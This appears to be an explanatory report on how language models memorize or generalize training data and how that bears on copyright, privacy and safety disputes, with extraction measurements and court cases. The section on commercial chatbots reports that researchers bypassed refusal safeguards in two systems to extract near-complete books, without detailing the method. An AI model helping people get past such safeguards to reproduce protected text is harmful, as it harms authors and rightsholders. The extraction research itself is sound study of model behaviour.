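# Memorization versus generalization in arguments about AI policy

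## What do memorization and generalization mean, and why do policy arguments depend on them?

Memorization and generalization are two things an AI model can do with its training data, the text, images or sound it learned from. If a user asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a well-known song, it may output them almost word for word. If the user then asks for a new verse in the songwriter's style, it may output lines that match nothing in its training data. The recited lyrics come from memorization, which means that the model encodes a specific piece of training data and someone can recover an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial part of it. The new verse comes from generalization, which means that the model performs well on inputs absent from its training data by using patterns found across many examples.

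Lawyers already argue over whether models memorize or generalize. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a US case about the chatbot Claude, music publishers allege that Anthropic wanted its models to memorize their lyrics and output them, according to *On Memorization* (2026), an essay from Authors Alliance, a non-profit that favours wide access to creative work. In its filing, Anthropic describes models that find statistical correlations in text and use them to create new, original outputs. Both descriptions can be true of one model because of how models learn.

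### How a language model learns and writes

A language model predicts text. Before training, software splits the training text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each part of a network influences the next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless.

Training then repeats one small step. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments build into the weights whatever improves the predictions, which can be a rhyme scheme, a fact about Paris, or the exact wording of a frequently repeated chorus. Training has no separate step for entering grammar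 rules or storing pages.

The model takes the user's prompt and computes the probabilities for the next token. A separate procedure, called sampling, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay by a computer scientist and a law professor, gives the example of "once upon a". A model with many fairy tales in its training data might give "time" a probability of 95% and "midnight" a small one, because Poe's "The Raven" opens with "Once upon a midnight dreary". A setting called temperature controls how closely sampling sticks to the likely tokens. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same answer every time. With other procedures, the same prompt may produce a song's real lyrics on one attempt and something else on the next.

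The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long verbatim output suggests that the model gave most of those tokens a high probability. If a model gives each token in a fifty-token passage a probability of 99%, it produces the whole passage in about 60% of attempts. At 50% per token, it produces the passage about once in a quadrillion attempts.

Developers of commercial chatbots usually train the underlying model further to follow instructions, and they combine it with other software, which may include a filter that blocks certain text without changing the model's weights. So a chatbot that refuses to print a song's lyrics may still run on a model that encodes them.

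### The four-part definition

Cooper and Grimmelmann's essay defines memorization in four parts. Someone must be able to reconstruct training data using the model, the result must be a "near-exact" copy, it must cover a "substantial portion" of the original, and the original must be one particular item, such as a single song or photograph. Even scholars who dispute the definition's legal consequences quote it.

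Reconstruction can use any method, including one nobody has invented yet. In 2023 a team led by Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while the model stopped and began to output other text, some of it copied from its training data, including a near-exact copy of a biography of the novelist Holly Black. On this definition, the model had memorized the biography during training, before the researchers discovered it.

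A "near-exact" copy can differ slightly from the original. Given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the image generator Stable Diffusion returned a photograph of her from its training data, grainier and slightly shifted but plainly the same picture. An OpenAI image model produced pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, England. Anyone would recognize the character, but no such photograph exists to copy, so Cooper and Grimmelmann class the pictures as generalization. They deliberately set no exact threshold, because images, text and music need different measures.

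The "substantial portion" requirement excludes stock phrases. Text researchers often set a threshold of fifty matching tokens, roughly 25 words, because a run that long rarely appears by accident. The copy must also be of a specific item, so imitating a genre or a songwriter's rhyming habits doesn't count.

Three neighbouring words name ways in which memorized material comes out:

- Extraction: a user deliberately gets the model to output memorized training data.
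- Regurgitation: the model outputs memorized training data, whether or not the user wanted it.
- Reconstruction: someone recovers the data by any method at all, prompting included.

Every extraction is therefore also a regurgitation, and every regurgitation is evidence of memorization. But a model may also have memorized a text that no known prompt brings out. The choice of word also affects who gets blamed. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, citing examples of GPT-4 continuing its articles, OpenAI answered that such prompting was misuse, which shifts the focus to the user. Calling the same behavior memorization shifts the focus to the developer, who chose the data and ran the training.

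Verbatim output alone does not prove that a model memorized a text, because a chatbot can repeat text from its prompt whether or not it trained on it. Cooper and Grimmelmann asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek* and then a parody about spices that they had just written, and it repeated both equally well.

Subtler tests can fail in the same way. Schwarzschild (2024), in *Rethinking LLM memorization*, proposed calling a phrase from the training data memorized if some prompt shorter than the phrase makes the model output it. Famous quotations passed this test, while news articles from after the training period did not. But Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, ran the same kind of search on Llama 2 13B and elicited both the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take and a remark of similar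 length that a basketball player made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended. One counterexample does not overturn Schwarzschild's averages, but it matters a good deal in court, where the dispute is usually about a single passage.

To remedy this, Cooper and colleagues propose a matched comparison. The researcher measures the probability the model assigns to the suspect text and to similar texts that cannot have been in the training data, and speaks of memorization only if the suspect text scores clearly higher. For books and the model Llama 3.1 70B, a fifty-token passage with a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ could pass this comparison. That probability is too high to be explained by the text's predictability, but so low that no user would ever see the passage. They therefore reserve the phrase "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison and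 that the model is nearly certain to output within a realistic number of attempts.

### Two other technical meanings

Computer scientists also use "memorization" for something that has little to do with verbatim output. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, wanted to separate what a model picks up from one document from what it would have learned anyway. Their measure, for a document x, is a subtraction:

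mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models that had x in training − average accuracy on x of models that did not

Accuracy is the share of a document's tokens that a model guesses correctly from the text before them. The researchers trained 400 small models on each of three collections of about two million documents, giving each model a random quarter of the collection. About a hundred models had therefore seen any given document, and three hundred had not. A document's score is the average accuracy of the models that saw it minus the average accuracy of those that didn't. An old press notice in capital letters scored 0.65, and a report about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28. Formulaic notices about new stock options, identical except for the company and the figures, scored about 0.04, because models that hadn't seen a particular notice had still seen many near-copies and could predict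 it well.

A hit song would behave like the stock notices. Its lyric sits on thousands of web pages, so removing one page changes almost nothing and that page's counterfactual score is close to zero. Yet the model has clearly memorized the lyric on Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition. The two results are compatible because the score is for a single page, while the definition is applied to the lyric itself. Removing every page that carries the lyric should make the score jump. A songwriter cares about the song wherever it appears, whereas someone whose home address appears on a single forgotten page cares about that page. The main drawback of the measure is that it requires training a large number of models, which is why Schwarzschild calls it impractical for legal use.

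Membership inference tries to determine whether a given item was in the training data. The tester computes a score for the item, such as the probability the model assigns to it, and declares it a member if the score exceeds a threshold. As *TRAP* (2026) points out, any such score can also serve as a measure of memorization, and counterfactual memorization works as a membership test too. But membership and memorization are different. Schwarzschild compares a comedian who performs someone else's jokes with a beginner who studies recordings of the greats. Both had the material, but only the first is stealing. A model cannot memorize what it never saw, so memorization implies membership, but most members cannot be recovered from the model. Cooper and colleagues also stress that a failed attempt at extraction does not show that the developer left the text out.

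*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) uses "memorization" in another sense, to mean the total number of bits that a model holds about a dataset. This total describes the whole model and does not identify any particular song or person.

### Why the two are not opposites

A single model both memorizes and generalizes, and the same weight updates during training produce both. Cooper and Grimmelmann describe memorization as one extreme on a continuum of ways to learn. Defenders of AI companies often say that models store only patterns. This is true in a sense, but a pattern can be detailed enough to be the text itself.

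Memorization can be desirable. A model should recite the fifty US states in alphabetical order without inventing any. Thousands of documents contain that list, and no single one explains the output, but a private phone number in a chatbot's answer may come from exactly one document. Both look like correctly recited facts, so a user cannot tell from the output whether it came from one document or many.

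The technical categories also don't match the legal ones. The list of states is memorized but harmless. The Telford pictures are generalization, but they could still infringe the copyright in Darth Vader as a character. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. That seems right for outputs, but it is less obviously right for the model, where the dispute is over whether something in the weights counts as a copy.

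### Four disputes

Copyright holders want to hold developers liable for the model itself as well as for its outputs. Liability for the model depends on whether the weights contain their works. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that a Munich court accepted this argument in a case about the song generator Suno, reasoning that the model copies the songs because they can be extracted from it.

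The distinction also matters in privacy law. If a model encodes a particular person's details, that person may have rights against whoever holds the model. There is much less basis for a privacy claim if the model has learned only what addresses generally look like.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if its training had not included certain data or knowledge. A legal duty to delete data achieves little if the data survives this procedure. Schwarzschild found that models that had supposedly unlearned a text could still reproduce it from short prompts.

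A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious, by leaving the relevant texts out of its training data. This works well if the model can only repeat what it has read, but less well if it can work out the same knowledge from ordinary biology.

### The legal terms

US copyright law defines "copies" as objects from which a work "can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated" by any method "now known or later developed". A Blu-ray disc of *Barbie* is a copy of the film, and so is a hard drive with a blurry version in another format. EU law uses the term reproduction, which includes partial and temporary reproductions. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work fits these terms, but this is disputed. Copying alone is also not infringement. According to Haviv and colleagues, the copied material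 must be original expression (facts and ideas are free to all), the result must be substantially similar to it, and no exception may apply. They also distinguish between copying while assembling the training data, inside the model, and in the output, and a court can rule differently on each.

Fair use is the main US exception to copyright. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. Memorization bears most directly on the market, since a model that outputs a whole book could replace a sale. Authors Alliance replies that an isolated passage does not compete with anything.

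The EU has a text and data mining exception rather than a general fair use defence. The exception lets people copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out. They may keep the copies only as long as the analysis requires, so the exception may not cover a lyric that remains in a model's weights after training.

EU law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, even if it is short or not secret. A phone number is personal data, although it is too short to count as memorized under a fifty-token test.

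## Who says that models copy, who says that they learn, and what does each side assume?

AI developers mostly say that models learn, while authors, publishers and collecting societies (which license works on their members' behalf) mostly say that models copy. Both sides have argued this to governments in consultation responses and hearings, and both make testable claims about models' weights.

### Developers: patterns, not copies

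Google has most directly denied that models keep copies of their training data. In *WIPO Conversations on AI*, a series of meetings at the UN's intellectual property agency, Google's copyright counsel, Ana Ramalho, told delegates that models learn the way humans learn to read, and that the training data does not stay in the model. Google (2025) told the UK government that there are "no copies of content in the model itself", only a network of weights that represents relationships between tokens. It added that no single text is necessary, because the value comes from the whole collection. Two think tanks take the same position, the British group Onward in *Permission to learn* and the US-based ITIF in its *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026).

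Models do sometimes output their training data, though, and Ramalho addressed this at the next WIPO session. Ramalho argued that researchers use "memorization" in a special sense, for the likelihood that an attack on a model produces something close to a training example, and that this does not imply a stored copy. According to Ramalho, such an attack works only if the attacker already suspects what was in the training data, writes suitable instructions, and picks material that appears there often. Repetition does matter a great deal, but the attacker needs no prior suspicion. Nicholas Carlini, who led several of the early extraction experiments, recalls in the blog post *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-2 produced verbatim training text when given no meaningful input at all. Ramalho also thought large language models less prone to the problem,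 but Carlini's team found somewhat less memorization in an image generator than in language models.

OpenAI concedes that its models sometimes reproduce training text. Responding to the *New York Times* lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) called memorization "a rare failure of the learning process" and regurgitation a bug that it was working to drive to zero. It blamed repetition for the newspaper's examples, which seemed to come from years-old articles that had spread across other websites. A year later, it told the UK government that developers can reduce the problem by removing duplicates from the training data, training a model to refuse requests to recite protected text, and running classifiers that block unwanted output (*UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary*, 2025). It also admitted that determined users will sometimes get around these measures, much as people evade the copy protection on an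 e-book by taking screenshots. The comparison fits poorly with OpenAI's denial that it stores works, since an e-book file contains the book.

In the United States the argument is more about purpose. OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that its models are "trained not to replicate works for consumption by the public", according to iphonewalle's *OpenAI Calls on U.S. Government to Let It Freely Use Copyrighted Material* (2025). Complete Music Update (2026) reported that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, now writes as if US law has already settled that training is fair use.

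A developer's stated purpose for a model is weak evidence of what its weights contain. Carlini borrows a distinction from some of his co-authors between the objective, which is the mathematical function that training optimizes, and the goal, which is what the developer wants from the result. The objective of an image generator like Stable Diffusion is to reconstruct training images from noisy versions of them, although nobody wants a model that reproduces its training set. Similarly, a language model's objective is only to predict the next token.

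In January 2026, Google's Roxanne Carter told a House of Lords committee that memorization was very rare even in the early models, and she credited output filters and other technical controls with managing it (Communications and Digital Committee, *AI and copyright*, 2026). When a committee member pointed out that memorization remains possible, Carter replied, "I do not think it does, actually," because the models are designed to produce wholly new work. But output filters cannot remove memorized text from a model's weights. *The AI Copyright Conundrum* (Melnitzer, 2026) cites a report in *The Atlantic* that researchers from Yale and Stanford used strategic prompts to get near-complete text of several books, including Orwell's *1984*, out of a major AI system.

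By July, Google was a little more careful. Its *Contribution to the Commission's Call for Evidence on a Targeted Initiative* (2026) describes filters that "help to prevent" exact replication, which allows for failures. Google also wants the law to treat a chatbot like a photocopier, so that the person who uses it to copy a book is liable and the manufacturer is not. The comparison fits a user who pastes in a text and asks for it back, but it fits badly when the user types only a title, because a photocopier can copy only what the user puts in.

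### Rightsholders: what comes out must be inside

The German collecting society GEMA, which won a case against OpenAI in November 2025, treats ChatGPT's outputs as evidence that the model's weights contain copies. Music Week's *GEMA welcomes German court ruling on ChatGPT copyright case* summarized the winning position as a claim that ChatGPT's systems contain copies of the lyrics and reproduce them in response to simple prompts. Melnitzer quotes a Canadian lawyer, Vincent Bergeron, who similarly says that the legal way to assess memorization is to look at the output.

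This inference is usually sound for a long, distinctive passage, but it fails if the text came from the prompt or from a web search that the chatbot ran while answering. GEMA doesn't depend on it entirely. Euronews (2025) reports that since 2024 GEMA has offered a licence that lets technology companies train on its catalogue. A developer could need such a licence for the copies it makes during training, even if the finished model could not reproduce a line.

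The Publishers Association made the same argument in Britain, with evidence that a model had reproduced part of a Harry Potter novel word for word. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* presents that evidence alongside Google's "learned relationships". To explain memorization, the government uses the example of a cartoon mouse that may still appear in many different pictures after a developer removes identical images. The model may then reproduce the mouse's features accurately, which the government calls memorization. Under the four-part definition, a new picture of the mouse is closer to generalization, like the pictures of Darth Vader in Telford. Two people can therefore agree on what the model did and still disagree about whether it "memorized" the mouse.

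Press publishers instead complain that they can't find out what a model trained on. News Media Europe, in its *Contribution to the Call for Evidence on a targeted initiative* (2026), told the European Commission that this is virtually impossible to know unless the developer discloses it. It also cites a 2024 Utrecht University study that confirmed that ChatGPT's training data included press content, and says that researchers have since replicated the result in six other countries. Both claims can be true because a test can show that a developer used an article, but not that the developer left it out.

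The publishers propose shifting the burden of proof. If something about a model's development or output made it plausible that the developer used a work, the law would presume the developer had used it until the developer showed otherwise. The presumption concerns whether the work was in the training data, so it could apply to a model that memorized nothing. It would also be wrong in some cases, because models can sometimes output short phrases that were not in their training data.

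Publishers and OpenAI both point to one mechanism, the copying of articles. News Media Europe complains that pirate websites copy paywalled articles, so developers can train on the copies without visiting the publisher's site. OpenAI says the articles its models regurgitate are the widely copied ones. If both are correct, a publisher's opt-out gives the least protection to the articles a model is most likely to memorize.

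### Personal data, open weights and dangerous knowledge

Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026) counts 432 responses to the European Commission's 2026 call for evidence, with 241 from rightsholders and 33 from the technology industry. The counts come from a language model and are approximate. European Digital Rights, the main network of digital rights groups, sent no response. So the EU's debate about what models store included almost none of the people who ask whether models store personal data.

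In 2024 the Austrian group noyb complained to its national regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the error. noyb treats whatever a model outputs about a person as information that the company holds and must be able to correct. Data protection authorities disagree about whether models store personal data. Hamburg's authority concluded in 2024 that language models do not, while the European Data Protection Board said that it depends on the model.

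Advocates of open-weight models have the most to lose if the weights contain copies, because every download would then distribute another copy. OpenUK (2025), which speaks for the open technology sector, told the UK government that mining text extracts "facts and patterns rather than expressive content". Other groups that favour openness propose levies that would be due however much a model memorized, so their proposals don't depend on OpenUK's claim. Open Future reports that Creative Commons and the copyright reform group COMMUNIA would keep the EU's mining exception and add a levy on commercial AI systems. Mistral, a French developer that publishes many of its models' weights, proposes a levy on commercial AI revenue to cover the main training stage.

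Safety researchers worry more about what a model knows than about whether it reproduces exact wording. Some want developers to filter hazardous material out of the training data, and others want to remove dangerous knowledge from finished models. Both groups assume that this knowledge can be separated from the rest, so that a model could lack knowledge of how to enhance viruses and still be good at biology. They are particularly interested in open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's output filter.

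The table restates each position as a claim that an experiment could contradict.

| Camp | Technical assumption | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, on the weights | Weights hold only statistics, and nobody can recover a particular work from them. | Someone recovers a long, near-exact passage that scores far above comparable texts from outside the training data. |
| Developers, on regurgitation | Memorization is a rare fault that better training removes. | Newer models with deduplicated training data still give up long passages at realistic cost. |
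| Authors, publishers and collecting societies | What a model can output, it stores. | A model outputs the passage just as readily when neither its training data, its prompt nor a web search contained it. |
| Press publishers seeking a presumption | Output that resembles an article shows that the developer trained on it. | Models that never saw the article produce equally close matches. |
| Privacy campaigners | A model that states a detail about a person holds that detail. | Models that never saw anything about the person give the same detail equally often. |
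| Open-weight advocates | Publishing weights passes on skills and facts but no protected works. | People who download the weights can extract whole works. |
| Safety researchers | Knowledge sits in separable pieces. | A filtered model works out the missing knowledge from ordinary science, or removing it damages neighbouring skills. |

Most of these assumptions are compatible. For example, "weights hold only statistics" and "what can be output is stored" can both be true of the same memorized lyric. Developers often make two claims that conflict more sharply, that nobody can recover a work from the weights and that reproducing works is a fault better training can remove. These conflict because if nobody can recover a work, there is no fault to remove.

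### Storing nothing and forgetting nothing

The UK government asked developers what they should do when a rightsholder opts out of AI training. OpenAI answered that models do not store works, and that nobody can currently make a model forget the patterns it learned from a piece of data. It concluded that opt-outs should apply only to future training. The first two claims seem to conflict, because forgetting implies that the model stored something.

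A model need not contain copies of its training documents. Training mixes the influence of each document into weights that every other document also shaped, so there may be no file to delete and no easy way to subtract one document's effect. A town's average income is similar, since nobody can work out one resident's income from the average alone, or remove it from the average without knowing what it was. If training did only this, rightsholders would have little to complain about.

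A memorized text is different because someone can extract it from the model. For such a text, "does not store" is true only in the narrow sense that the model has no database with the song in it. OpenAI's conclusion requires that nothing recoverable remains in the model, which is false for memorized works. The inability to forget then strengthens the rightsholder's position, because the developer has something it can reproduce and cannot remove. The two statements are consistent, but together they don't justify leaving existing models alone.

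ITIF overstates the difficulty when it calls retraining after a late opt-out "technically impossible", because a developer can train a new model from scratch without the work, though at great expense. OpenAI itself objected to repeated removal and retraining mainly because of cost and delay.

People in the safety debate also claim that models can't forget, and they use this to argue for acting early. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it filtered some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats out of their training data. This is compatible with the claim that no single text matters much, because a filter removes many texts at once. But it means that a developer can choose which subjects a model learns about, and a publisher with a large archive could reasonably ask why developers can't filter out its archive too.

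Campaigners and rightsholders also make claims that fit together awkwardly. In noyb's complaint, the model gave a wrong date of birth. It may have guessed the date, so there may be no stored record to erase, but the company is still publishing a falsehood about someone. A privacy claim based only on the idea that models copy would miss this harm.

### Carlini's complaint

Lawyers on both sides cite Carlini's experiments, and in March 2025 he objected to how they use them. He wrote the papers to study privacy and security. A typical worry is that a hospital trains a model on patient records and releases it, and an attacker then recovers someone's medical history. His teams therefore looked for phone numbers, addresses and photographs of faces, and prompted the models as an attacker would. They reported only what they could prove, so their results are a lower bound on memorization and don't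 estimate how much a typical user would see.

As a result, the numbers are easy to misread when cited elsewhere. Some people cite the GPT-2 paper as showing that models memorize just 600 examples out of billions, but the researchers checked only 1,800 candidates, by hand, and stopped once they had made their point. A filing stressed that only 109 of 175 million generated images closely matched the training data. But the team had started from 350,000 training images, picked as likely to be memorized, and generated 500 pictures for each. The rate per training image is about 1 in 3,200, not the 1 in 1.6 million or so that the filing implied. Carlini thinks even the corrected rate is no use for copyright, because a search for artistic works might have found many more matches.

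Carlini is equally critical of those who say that models copy. Getty Images cited the same paper to support its claim that Stable Diffusion copies its photographs, but his team had found no Getty images among the copies. Programmers suing over GitHub's coding assistant Copilot quoted the finding that bigger models memorize more. The court was not persuaded because the study did not concern their code, and Carlini agrees. Almost all the text his team extracted from ChatGPT was boilerplate that appears all over the internet. That was enough to prove a privacy risk, but it is weak evidence that models copy novels.

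He says that models sometimes output training data, and that "to deny this happens is to deny science". He thought an author who claimed that a model reproduces an entire book would probably be wrong, though he did not consider it technically impossible. The extraction of near-complete books that Melnitzer describes has since made that claim much easier to believe for some books. He advises lawyers to study the model in dispute and collect their own evidence. GEMA did roughly that in Munich, where it prompted ChatGPT for the chorus of a German hit, "Atemlos", and gave the court the result to compare with the original, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

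## How much of its training data does a model memorize?

In Munich, GEMA only had to show that ChatGPT could reproduce particular lyrics. Researchers estimate how much a model memorizes overall by running a similar test on thousands of passages and counting the successes. The result depends heavily on which passages they choose, how many attempts they allow and how exact the copy has to be.

### The standard test

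To measure memorization, researchers prompt a model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data. The model continues by greedy decoding, and the passage counts as extracted only if the next 50 tokens match the original exactly. The share of passages extracted is the extraction rate, which developers often publish when they release a model. The test suits models that continue whatever text they receive. Chatbots tend to reply to an unfinished passage instead of completing it, so researchers need other methods for them.

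Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, and that answer can differ slightly from the original text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* on which Meta's Llama 1 13B, a model with 13 billion weights, fails the standard test because its greedy continuation differs slightly from Fitzgerald's text. With ordinary sampling, the same model writes the exact text about one time in seven, so ten attempts would probably produce it at least once.

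### A probability instead of a yes or no

The probabilistic version of the test measures p, the chance that one attempt produces the exact text, which is the product of its 50 token probabilities:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

On average, the text appears once in every 1/p attempts. In the earlier example of 0.99 per token, p is about 0.61. If every token has a probability of 0.9, p is about 0.005, and the text appears once in roughly 200 attempts. The researcher can calculate p without making those attempts, because a single run of the model over the real passage gives all 50 probabilities.

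Two hundred attempts is an average, so a user may need more. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the 0.9 example, 200 attempts give about a 64% chance of at least one success, and a 95% chance takes about 580. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to models that fill in blanks across a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The chance of an exact copy generally rose with the number of rounds.

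Researchers usually count a passage as extracted if the probability p of the model generating it is at least 0.001, or one success in a thousand attempts. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a 50-token passage meets it only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least about 0.87.

An exact-match rule also rejects copies that any reader would accept. For the *Gatsby* passage, the chance of the exact text is 14%, but the chance of a version within five token changes is at least 72%. This matters for overall rates too. Cooper and colleagues ran four versions of the test on one model, OLMo 2 32B, with the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data:

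| | Exact copies only | Up to five token changes |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The highest extraction rate is about four times the lowest, depending on the version of the test, and none of the rates is wrong. Lucky guesses don't explain the extra successes, because Wikipedia passages from after the model's training period scored close to zero on every version. The gaps grow with model size, so the standard test undercounts most for the largest models. When Llama 2 70B was tested on *Gatsby*, 1,606 passages counted as extracted only if small changes were allowed. For four-fifths of those, the model had no chance of producing the exact text, often because of a small difference such as a space after a dash.

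A claim such as "the model memorizes 1% of its training data" means little without the rule for counting text as memorized. Even with that rule, the figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether the model memorized the particular work at issue in a copyright case.

### Whole books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorization one book at a time in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and others used for training. Half of the 200 were chosen at random, and the rest included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

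Researchers slid a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that the model would produce the second half of the window given the first. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping windows. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that lie inside at least one 50-token continuation with a probability of 0.1% or more.

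Most models memorized little or nothing of most books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, could complete only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. Its coverage was below 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, but about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. About 43% of the Harry Potter book is in continuations that the model outputs in at least half of attempts.

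The average doesn't show that spread. A model would average 0.6% coverage of Books3 if it had memorized about 1,200 ordinary books whole and nothing else, or if it had memorized two pages of every book. Actual coverage varies widely between books, and a book's fame only roughly predicts it. Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, which came from the random half of the sample, had 49% coverage in Llama 3.1 70B.

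Models of similar size also differ a great deal in how much they memorize. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 4% in DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% in Qwen 2.5 72B. Among Meta's models, newer versions generally memorized more of particular books than older versions of about the same size. This is some evidence against OpenAI's description of memorization as a rare failure that developers are driving toward zero, although it reflects Meta's training choices and not OpenAI's.

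High coverage does not prove that anyone can get the whole book out, because the test supplies 50 correct tokens before every continuation. So the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let it continue from its own output. They used beam search, which keeps several likely versions of the text going at once and finally picks the most probable. They also inserted the chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, but gave it no other help. It produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, which scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

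To check for false positives, they also tested the method on a novel published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. It found no memorized text except the copyright notice and some well-known quotations. No other passage reached even a trillionth of the 0.1% threshold, which suggests that the threshold is too strict and that the method misses a lot of memorized text.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, by Cooper and colleagues, compares each book with a later one by the same author that the model could not have seen, and counts a passage as memorized if it scores above everything in the later book. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. With 100,000 attempts per passage, a user could expect to extract 12.3% of the book word for word, or 18.7% with small changes. Much of the remaining memorized text would realistically never reach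 a user. In a legal dispute, the 68.5% figure would support the argument that the weights are a copy, while the 12.3% figure is relevant to what users can obtain.

### Whole books in commercial chatbots

Open-weight models are easy to study because researchers can see the probability the model assigns to each token. Companies that run commercial systems show only the output, and they add safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems in August and September 2025. They gave each system the opening words of a book, then repeatedly asked it to continue. They had to bypass safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 before either would start, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request without this step.

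To count as recovered, text had to appear in the right order and in near-exact runs of at least 100 words. These were the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with the cost of the main run:

| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
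| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of Orwell's *1984* and of two books that are out of copyright, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. A small percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of the much longer *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced is about 3,700 words.

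Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking. Each figure comes from a single run, and they tuned the settings separately for each system to get as much text as possible. They tried only thirteen books that could have been in the training data, and chose most of them because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily. Even so, most runs recovered 10% or less. They failed to extract the novel *The Duchess War* from any of the four systems. They also failed with a book published in July 2025, after the systems' training, as expected if the method finds only memorized text.

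Some text that did not count as recovered still resembled the books. When asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote new prose with the same characters in the same scene, but none of it matched the original for long enough to count. Like the Darth Vader pictures, such text could infringe copyright without being memorized.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cost more than $100 a run, which makes it a poor way to pirate a novel that sells for a few dollars, but Gemini 2.5 Pro usually cost less than a dollar. The Gemini result, published in January 2026, contradicts what Google's Roxanne Carter told the House of Lords committee the same month.

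### How much could a model hold?

Extraction tests find particular passages, but researchers can also estimate the total amount of information that a model's weights could hold. *How much do language models memorize?* does this by training small models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on random strings of tokens. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits of information and each string carried 704. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict one better than chance only if its weights hold information about that string. The researchers added up this information over all the strings and kept enlarging the dataset until the total stopped rising.

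Memorization levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight (usually called "bits per parameter"), and this hardly changed with the size of the model. Storing each weight with twice as many digits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so most of the extra digits hold no memorized data. Other estimates are similar. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimated 2 bits per weight by training models on invented facts, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimated 2 to 4.

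Take a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, which are the figures for one of Meta's Llama 3 models:

8 billion weights × 3.6 bits ≈ 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

29 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

The model can store about one bit, enough for a single yes-or-no answer, for every 520 tokens of its training text, or roughly a page. Even if a very good compression program could shrink ordinary text to 4 bits per token, the training text would take up 60 trillion bits. The model could hold about one two-thousandth of that if it used all its capacity for storing text and none for grammar or facts. Developers are therefore right that a model can't contain a copy of everything it trained on.

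The same calculation gives a very different result for a single book. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* has about 80,000 words, or roughly 105,000 tokens. At 4 bits per token, storing it takes 420,000 bits, which is less than one part in 60,000 of the model's capacity. The book makes up about seven billionths of the training text, so a model that memorized the whole book and nothing else would have an average memorization rate of 0.0000007%. A model can therefore have a tiny average rate and still recall nearly all of a famous book, and a court given only the average learns almost nothing about how much of a particular book the model memorized.

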